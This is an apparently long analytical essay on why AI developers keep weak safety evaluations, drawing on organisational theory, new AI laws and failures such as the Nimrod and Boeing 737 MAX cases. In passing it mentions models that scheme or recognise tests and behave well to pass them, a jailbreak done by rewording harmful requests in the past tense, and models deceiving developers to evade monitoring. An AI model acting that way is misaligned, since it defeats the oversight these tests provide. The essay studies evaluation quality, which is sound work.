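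A social media company in the same study provides an example of means-ends decoupling. Its AI writes comments under users' posts, and each of four team members checks the comments for a different set of forbidden keywords. One member said the team discussed only the assigned keywords and had no broader goal to discuss. The team could do this job perfectly and still learn little about whether the comments were harmful. For example, if only one in five harmful comments contained a listed word, the team would miss the other four.

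An auditor can find a policy-practice gap by checking whether the team ran the test. The same check makes a means-ends gap worse, because it adds an auditor's approval to a result that provides little evidence.

Ali and colleagues summarize the theory as predicting that means-ends decoupling is most likely when outcomes are hard to measure, when people inside the organization champion an outside cause, and when the organization has to satisfy groups with conflicting ideas of its purpose. AI developers meet all three conditions. Sincere safety staff may even contribute to the problem by making sure that a promised test takes place, since their sincerity does not make the test informative.

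Bromley and Powell also predict that organizations with a means-ends gap will develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves perpetually, and divert resources from their core goals. AI developers have added review panels and often rewritten their safety frameworks. But a developer that was learning quickly about a new technology would do these things too, so they are good evidence of decoupling only if the tests stay equally uninformative through every reform.

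A gap between policy and practice does not prove that anyone set out to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, some gaps were intentional and others emerged unplanned. An AI developer could similarly end up with a test that is only for show because the policy team promised a test, the evaluation team built what it could in the time available, and nobody checked the result against the promise.

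### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019), a paper on workplace safety, distinguishes activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments ("safety work"), from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries, and they divide it into four kinds.

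| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Workplace example | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that people care about safety | A short talk about safety at the start of a meeting | A safety segment at a company meeting |
| Demonstrated | Convince outsiders | A written work plan to show to an inspector | A system card |
| Administrative | Run the system of rules and records | Compiling injury statistics | Tracking which tests are complete |
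| Physical | Change the conditions of work | Providing safer tools | Retraining a model or adding a filter |

One activity can belong in several rows. A red-teaming exercise leads to physical safety work if engineers fix what it finds. If the company only reports that the exercise took place, it is just demonstrated safety work.

*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian safety inspectors, explains why evidence of activity replaces evidence of safety. Whether a worker has the right tools, or a colleague nearby to help, can change from one day to the next, and an inspector can't watch all the time. Provan and Rae describe crews who maintain water systems at the roadside. The crews' own company had to phone a supervisor to find out where they were, and they might work differently once the supervisor arrived. Documents are much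 easier to inspect, so regulators end up regulating documents, and companies produce documents for regulators.

Rae told the inspectors that most safety work can prevent an injury only through a chain of steps. Training, for instance, has to change what people know, and that knowledge has to change what they do. A safety evaluation depends on a similar chain. The test has to detect the danger, someone has to recognize what the result means, managers have to act on it, and the remedy has to work. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the company would fix only about 41% of its dangerous models. A system card that lists the tests and their scores mainly provides evidence about the first step.

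Provan warned that strict checking can make things worse. When inspectors focus on whether people meet a requirement, they stop asking whether it is a good one, and workers hide what they really do. Field staff at one company told him, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." Similarly, if a reviewer asks an AI developer only whether it ran every test on its list, an evaluator who skipped a saturated test to try a better one could have good reason to keep quiet about it.

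Provan also called safety "a point of consensus amongst stakeholders", not a standard to meet. This may describe how organizations decide they have done enough, but it is a poor definition of safety for an AI model. A company, its customers and its regulator could all agree that a model was safe when it was not, just as NASA and its contractor agreed that damage to the space shuttle's seals was an acceptable risk.

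Their theory could be too cynical about safety staff, so it should be checked against what those staff do. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) draws on monthly interviews with 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals over six months, and on more than 240 hours that one researcher spent observing such work from inside. The professionals did mostly administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and the researchers found no work aimed directly at reducing the risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was supposed to achieve. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority.

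Twelve people are a small sample, and two of the three researchers had proposed the theory. Senior safety staff may also do little physical safety work because line managers control the equipment. AI evaluators are often closer to what they assess, since many write the tests and some help fix the models. But the finding about objectives suggests asking each evaluator what result would change a decision. If several cannot answer, their employer has reason to suspect that the tests are mainly for show.

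### What laws and promises require

Governments have begun to ask developers for evidence that they run safety evaluations. Four sets of rules and promises matter most for the largest developers, and they differ in whether they require that a test be run or that it work.

| Rule or promise | Status in December 2026 | What developers do | Is there a duty to use tests that work? |
|---|---|---|---|
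| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize risk assessments | No, but misleading statements about risk can break the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | No, though a regulator can add rules |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act | Choose suitable evaluations and run them rigorously | Closest to yes |
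| White House Accord | Voluntary | Set up internal teams, auditors and board reviews | No |

SB 53's strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, such a company must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. These provisions do not set a standard for how good an evaluation must be. A company could meet them with a question set that every model passes, as long as it described the question set in its framework and reported the results honestly.

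SB 53's ban on misleading statements may give the law more force. A company that knew a test was uninformative but presented it as evidence of low risk could break the law. A company that sincerely trusted the test would have a better defence, because the law exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The law is therefore better suited to catching deception than probative blindness, although a court could find it unreasonable to trust a very weak test.

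SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and these reports could reveal dangers that evaluations missed. But most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so companies wouldn't have to report many near misses. One useful exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

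An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient. Transparency can still help outsiders find a weak test, but only if developers publish enough detail to show what the test would have detected.

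New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that both require companies to publish frameworks explaining their own approach to catastrophic risk. Earlier drafts of New York's law also required a third-party audit, but legislators left this out of the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that amendments in March 2026 cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the law's additional duties. New York's financial regulator could still make the law more demanding because it has broad rulemaking power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements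 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts more emphasis on the quality of the tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. It has sections on suitable evaluations, rigorous testing, qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and independent outside assessors. A developer that took these seriously would have to ask whether a test measured the right thing. But "suitable" and "rigorous" are matters of judgment, and a company could fill in a template without changing what its evaluators do.

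The White House Accord is the newest of the four. President Trump published it on 29 September 2026 with the signatures of six American AI companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the companies promised to set up their own safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

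These deadlines require a company to have a team, an auditor, a plan, some standards and a meeting, and it could meet them all without improving a single evaluation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. At the signing, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). This is a reasonable aim, but an audit can build confidence even when that confidence is unjustified.

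How much outside audits help will depend largely on what the auditors can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) finds that outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in other industries, such as wide use of non-public information. An auditor who reads only finished reports can check that tests took place, but to judge whether the tests work, the auditor would need the models' answers and the results of trying each test on models with known flaws. Auditors' incentives also matter, because the companies they audit hire them.

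### How companies shape the meaning of compliance

When a law is vague, the companies it regulates can help decide what it means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do. Many employers wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaint procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the proper way to comply. Over time, judges began to treat the existence of such procedures as evidence that an employer was fair, often without asking whether the procedures worked.

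The early steps of this process are visible in AI, where developers had designed the main evidence of compliance with SB 53 before the law existed. Legislators noted in its text that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The legislators then made such frameworks compulsory, told the largest companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and accepted a system card as a way to publish the required report.

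This isn't necessarily bad, since hardly anyone else had experience testing these models. The comparison with Edelman's employers would be much closer if regulators or judges began to treat a detailed system card as proof that a developer had tested its model well. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a similar argument about privacy by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that companies produced extensive documentation and stressed procedures over results, which left consumers with weak protection.

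### Ethics staff at technology companies

Interviews with AI ethics staff are the closest earlier evidence of how such work fares inside technology companies. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers, and spent about 40 hours at talks and workshops in 2022. Coworkers usually welcomed the ethics workers' aims, but managers gave them little authority. The main obstacles were launch deadlines, performance targets and constant reorganization (one intern had three bosses in three months).

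The performance targets encouraged people to measure things even when the measurements meant little. When ethics workers recommended tools for checking whether a model treated different groups fairly, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no good answer. A target score gives an engineer a clear task, but it can hide that nobody knows how the score relates to harm.

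Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the ethics teams who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said the company was well managed and that "issues like that rarely surface", but academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have taken the existence of launch reviews as evidence that they worked.

A year later, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had done so within three years. By then, ethics staff had often made their work routine through formal release processes, documentation and reusable tools, but they still had little power over products. They could win changes when they presented a problem as one of regulation or product quality, but these arguments rarely helped with other ethical concerns. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result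 "minimum viable ethics". This pattern fits Bromley and Powell's expectation that organizations will carry out their policies more faithfully without getting much closer to the policies' goals.

Both studies relied mainly on ethics staff, who have reason to notice when colleagues ignore them, and many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part. Much of the work concerned fairness in ordinary products, where a company may see little to gain from a delay. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons has more powerful supporters, including some AI company leaders. Ren and colleagues' interviews suggest that the problem extends to red teaming, but comparable interviews with evaluators at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be much better evidence.

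### What a display can achieve

Rae and Provan argue that even when safety work prevents no injuries, organizations may need it to make sense of safety in an uncertain world and to convince others that they are doing enough. Without it, organizations could not pursue their main business. An AI developer that published no evaluations might lose customers and invite stricter laws, even if its models were safe.

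A display can also support better work. A company that sets up an evaluation team to impress regulators has still hired people who know how to test models, and they may use their position to build a test that works. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews lend this some support, because ethics staff used regulation to argue for changing products. But the same people also have to spend time on the display. A weak test that takes an hour is probably worth keeping if outsiders want it, but not one that takes up most of the team's time before a release.

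Public promises can also come to bind a company that did not take them seriously at first. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (2012) describes how critics use a company's own words against it until ignoring them would hurt the company. The Midas Project does this to AI developers. It could accuse xAI of breaking a rule about dishonest models only because xAI had published the rule. SB 53 goes further and makes a large developer's framework legally binding.

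However, binding promises give companies a reason to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria and found that some developers seemed to have weakened their commitments over time without explanation. Published documents cannot show what happens inside a company, so one with a vague framework may still test its models well. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, which makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly but does not address frameworks that were vague from the start.

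The most useful promises would be about results that a worthless test could not produce. For instance, a developer could commit to planting flaws in some of its models before each release and publishing how many each test caught. The developer would still be trying to impress outsiders, but it would need tests that worked to do so.

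## Explanations that do not rest on routines

A weak test may also stay in use for reasons that have little to do with habit, false lessons or a need to look diligent. Managers may keep it because it lets them ship a product, or researchers may not know how to build a better one. It may also take few enough resources to be worth running despite its weakness.

### Interest and the amoral calculator

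The simplest suspicion is that companies keep weak tests because strong ones would cost them money. Scholars of corporate crime have a similar model, the "amoral calculator", in which managers under competitive pressure break the law unless they expect the penalties to outweigh the gains. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) traces this model to work by Robert Kagan and John Scholz.

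A manager who keeps a weak safety evaluation often breaks no law and so may face no penalty. Suppose a company could replace a test that flags 30% of dangerous models with one that flags 90%. If 10% of models are dangerous and both tests wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the share of models flagged rises from 7.5% to 13.5%. If each flag delays a launch at a cost of $200 million, the better test costs the company an extra $12 million per model on average.

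The better test also cuts the share of models that are dangerous and still get released from 7% to 1%. If one in ten of those would cause a disaster costing the company $1 billion, the better test saves the company $6 million per model. That is less than the test costs it, so the company does better with the weak test. But if the same disaster would cost everyone else $10 billion, the better test would save them $60 million per model. These numbers are invented, but they show that a company can have good financial reasons to keep a weak test even if none of its managers wants to hurt anyone.

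Vaughan cites two famous cases that seem to fit the model. In a study of price fixing in the heavy electrical equipment industry, the criminologist Gilbert Geis quoted chief executives who said they had known the practice was illegal. At Ford, documents showed managers comparing the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost without a redesign.

A case at the rating agency Standard & Poor's is closer to a weak safety test. S&P used a computer model to rate collateralized debt obligations (investments built from bundles of debt) and had developed an updated version called E3. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, a managing director reported in July 2005 that the agency had "toned down and slowed down" the release of E3 after negative feedback. One investment bank had said that E3 would make S&P miss "potential business opportunities".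 The Justice Department reported that S&P later agreed to a $1.375 billion settlement and admitted that effects on its business had partly determined how it tested and introduced updates.

Comparable documents about an AI developer's tests are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from the engineer at a Chinese shopping company who wanted the company to be the second least compliant in AI safety. The engineer told Ren and colleagues that it put shareholders first because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. Another participant tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup, which at first fell short of Apple's App Store standards. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Choosing an easier test would not have let the company ship the app, because Apple controlled access to the store.

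Vaughan doubts that calculation explains most organizational misconduct. She cites a review of 17 cases in public bodies, only two of which involved careful weighing of pros and cons. Her main evidence is the *Challenger* disaster. She found no rule violations, so she called the launch a "mistake, not misconduct". People had at first thought that managers broke safety rules to stay on schedule, because the shuttle program depended on income from satellite companies and more flights meant more income.

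More broadly, she objects that the model takes people's preferences as given. At NASA, years of earlier decisions had shaped what engineers and managers considered reasonable, and they expected the launch to bring benefits, not harm.

This is a strong argument against assuming that managers knowingly chose danger, but a weaker one against explanations based on interest. Vaughan accepts that production pressure played a critical role, and a financial interest can influence people who never consciously weigh it. NASA also had more reason to fear a disaster than some AI developers do, because everyone would know that an exploded shuttle was NASA's. If a model helped someone commit a crime, investigators might never connect the crime to the developer.

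*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developer. In the safety case, Google DeepMind acknowledged that economic incentives to reduce oversight could undermine the argument, but it offered no organizational commitments to counter them.

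### Evaluations as publicity

Some critics think evaluations serve developers' publicity more than safety. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) describes how red teaming can become "security theater" that supports an image of responsible innovation.

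Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argue that developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering and weakened their meaning, which gives systems "a veneer of safety". They note that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no test exists for vehicles in general. A developer could reply that a general-purpose model has no single use to certify, but then a good general score cannot show that the model is safe for a particular military use, which is their main concern.

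Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming results can be good publicity too, because a test that shows a model can scheme or help with a cyberattack also shows that the model is powerful. Leicht thinks developers promote such results through their system cards and the access they give to evaluators. When a developer releases the model anyway, people get used to ignoring the warnings.

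Opposing motives make the interest explanation harder to test. A company in a hurry to launch would prefer reassuring tests, while one that wants attention would prefer frightening ones. Almost any set of tests would fit one motive or the other, so anyone who proposes this explanation needs to say beforehand which motive they expect to matter more.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, similarly criticizes outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The author argues that evaluators depend on developers for access to models and so "de facto help with their PR". People inside these organizations told the author that they could not criticize developers publicly without losing access. The author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed.

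The essay also argues that evaluators draw effort away from regulation and sometimes have reason to side with developers against it. The author thinks evaluators reverse the burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

Readers who defended the evaluators replied that laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 exist, and that evaluators helped get such laws passed. One argued that lawmakers can more easily make testing compulsory if competent testers already exist. Another thought it natural for evaluators to hire from AI companies, since financial regulators also need people who understand the industry. This reader accepted, however, that the fear of losing access was a better criticism.

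Both sides may be right, because evaluators can help a company's reputation and also prepare the way for stricter laws. Neither effect explains why a developer would choose a weak test over a strong one. To explain that choice, the critics would have to show that the weak test is better for publicity or less likely to delay a launch.

### When nobody has a better test

Developers may also keep weak tests because how to test models well is still an unsolved scientific problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws, which were all of a common type. When researchers gave the model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them after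 several attempts.

The difficulty depends on the risk. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, for instance by using a version without safety training, provided nobody could steal it. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about a model that acts on its own goals. Testers can set a trap to catch it misbehaving, but they can't rule out bad intentions if it behaves well, because it may have recognized the test.

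Predicting what future models will do is also hard. Developers look for simpler "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the two could appear together, or that the dangerous ability could arrive before the next scheduled test.

Rare harms pose a separate statistical problem, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out for tests in which no prompt produces a harmful answer. Kaur compares a worse model, which gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, with a better one that does so half as often. After *n* independent prompts with no harmful answer, the odds that the model is the worse one change by a factor of

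[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is the worse one, and it gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used benchmark AdvBench. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance that it is the worse model falls to 0.8%. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance falls only to 7.9%, and if *p* is 1 in 100,000, it hardly changes. Even with 100,000 prompts, finding no harmful answers would halve the odds only if *p* was at least about 1.4 in 100,000.

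A larger question set is therefore a poor way to test for very rare harms, but a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones could still work. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign failed, the chance that the model was dangerous would fall from 10% to about 1.2%. A question set for harms that occur once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. The campaign's success rates are hypothetical, and the problem of finding a method that achieves them remains unsolved.

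Other recent work describes similar limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and in the real world. For example, researchers bypassed safety training just by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes researchers who want tests to show how likely scheming is and under what conditions it occurs, because finding one prompt that produces it is not enough.

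The scientific explanation is convincing for deceptive models and very rare harms, but less so for weaknesses in testing that developers already know how to fix. Testers can prompt a model to reason step by step, or try their tests on models with planted flaws, without waiting for a breakthrough. Scientific limits also cannot explain why a company would present a weak result as a strong one. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why their results indicate safety. A company could give its reasons, or admit that it has none, using its current methods.

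### When a weak test is worth its price

A weak test may be worth paying for. If a question set costs $1,000 to run and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a mistake that would cost $10 million, it saves $10,000 on average. The mistake could be a basic one, such as releasing a version of the model with a safety filter switched off. The test would be worth running even if it could not detect subtler dangers.

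Simple tests also give useful lower bounds on a model's abilities. If a model completes a cyberattack in a simple test, its developer knows that safeguards must cover at least that ability. For common harms, a clean result can also be strong evidence. Kaur calculates that when *p* is 1 in 100, 520 prompts without a harmful answer provide 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful answer.

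Keeping the same test makes models easier to compare, and the seven-release example showed that a familiar test can be the better choice for a team with few releases ahead. But comparisons can mislead, because a company could report progress on safety when it had done nothing specific to reduce the risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites research showing that scores on safety benchmarks often rise because models have become more capable in general.

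An inexpensive test can still do harm if it encourages mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become the practical reason for releasing a model even though they miss the most important failures. If a $1,000 test leads managers to skip a better one, the harm may far outweigh the savings. Low cost is a good reason to run a weak test, but not to rely on it for a decision it cannot support.

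### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about which tests developers keep.

| Main explanation | What should happen | Observations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Tests that block releases disappear first, and harmless weak ones stay | Mixed: xAI exempted a model that broke its honesty limit, but Amazon added safeguards after a bad result |
| Scientific limit | A better method spreads soon after someone shows that it works | Mixed: developers replaced some saturated tests quickly, but few report human trials |
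| Low cost | Developers keep weak tests for limited purposes and base decisions on stronger evidence | Some support: Anthropic reused old AI research tasks but based its decision on other evidence |
| Routine | Weak tests survive even where replacing them is cheap and would not delay a release | No clear public case |

The observations are too few to show which explanation is right, and most fit more than one. A company might avoid human trials because they are expensive, because they could delay a launch, or because its staff lack practice in running them. It might drop a test that blocks releases because the test was inconvenient or because it kept flagging safe models. The lack of a clear case for routine as the cause is also weak evidence against it, since developers rarely publish what a replacement would have cost or whether anyone considered one.

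The explanations can also combine. Managers might choose an easy test because it suits the launch schedule, and their successors might keep it because nobody remembers the reason for it. Asking current staff about their motives would then reveal the routine but not the scheduling concern that led to it.

An experiment could separate the explanations better. An outside body could build a replacement for a weak test, show that it catches more planted flaws and can run overnight, and offer it free to several developers. If cost or lack of knowledge was the obstacle, most developers should adopt it quickly. If they adopted it only for tests whose results could not delay a launch, self-interest would be the most likely explanation. If they agreed that it was better but kept using only the old test, even where no launch was at stake, that would be good evidence that routine was the obstacle.

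## Four cases from other industries

Records showing why a weak test survived are easier to find in other industries, where official investigators have obtained internal documents and researchers have interviewed the people who made the decisions. Four well-documented cases involve a military aircraft, an airliner, a financial stress test and a drug-prevention program for schools.

### The Nimrod safety case

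The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) began flying in 1969. In September 2002, new regulations made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft. The people preparing one had to find the hazards that could destroy the aircraft, judge how serious they were and deal with them before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

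On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. In the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he wrote that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

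The safety case got basic facts wrong, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several of the errors. According to the safety case, the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had none. The hot duct was said to operate only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight. The false claim about fire suppression was worse than no claim at all, because it gave readers a reason to stop worrying about fire.

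Some people at BAE knew the work was unfinished. The company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fatal fire hazard was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

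The ministry and QinetiQ therefore suffered from probative blindness, but the BAE staff who hid the open hazards did not, because they knew how much was missing. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were the people best able to correct the errors. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that none of them had helped to write the safety case and that very few knew it existed.

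Haddon-Cave attributed the poor work mainly to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those who wrote and checked the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew. The 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so roughly the first 20 years of flying could not have shown whether it was dangerous. The RAF also began to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had raised no alarm, which Haddon-Cave called a normalization of deviance, the term Vaughan had used for *Challenger*.

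The ministry was also short of money and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organization had to cut costs by 20% in about five years while repeatedly reorganizing. In 1998 a review team warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader later said he had felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him.

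Hollow safety cases had already attracted public criticism. A witness told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inquiry began reporting in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started, so the criticism was available to the people preparing it.

Major changes came only after the crash and the review. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and created an independent regulator for military aviation, as Haddon-Cave noted in a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). He wanted to keep safety cases, which he considered invaluable when people used them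 properly, but as shorter "risk cases" written in-house with the help of crews and maintenance staff. The reform was only partly successful. The Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases were all too often just a store of evidence with no clear argument connecting it.

Superstitious learning best explains why so few people looked hard for hazards. They credited the aircraft's design for a safety record that was partly luck. Once they believed they already knew the aircraft was safe, the safety case became ritualized compliance. Commercial interest may explain why BAE presented unfinished work as complete, but the ministry had nothing to gain from losing its own aircraft.

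The competency trap explains this case poorly. The requirement for a safety case was new, so the ministry was not sticking with a method because its staff had mastered it. A scientific limit is also a poor explanation, since a member of the ground crew could have pointed out that the fire suppression system did not exist.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that the design is safe. Engineers rate how serious each possible failure would be, and a more serious rating requires stronger protection, such as a second sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the aircraft, but it delegates much of the detailed work to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees are called authorized representatives.

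The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS was originally designed to work only at high speed and to move this surface by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could repeat the movement. After the crashes, the FAA said the change had not triggered a further safety assessment because it did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight.

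Boeing's assessment also depended on pilots recognizing a fault and correcting it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by reproducing the unwanted tail movement, but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A failed sensor would also set off several cockpit alarms. Pilots in the test therefore had to handle only one problem, while in a real emergency they would first have to work out which of several warnings mattered.

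MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, even though every 737 MAX carried two. The failure of that sensor triggered MCAS on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. The pilots could not counteract it, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says that relying on one sensor was contrary to long-standing engineering principles and to an FAA requirement.

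Several people at Boeing each knew part of the problem, but they would have needed to share what they knew to see how dangerous MCAS had become. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this condition within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation but did not pass them on to the FAA. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

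Boeing had commercial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. The company wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a plan to downplay MCAS, because presenting it as a new function might have led to more scrutiny and training. Its preliminary findings also list production pressure, concealment of crucial information, and conflicts of interest among the authorized representatives.

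The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX stayed in place after the first crash. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the problem, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

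Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to return in November 2020. Congress tightened the rules on certification and delegation the following month. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, although a jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.

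Interest explains this case best, because Boeing stood to lose money if regulators examined MCAS more closely. That doesn't mean anyone at Boeing calculated that crashes would be worth the savings. The crashes cost the company billions of dollars, according to *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020).

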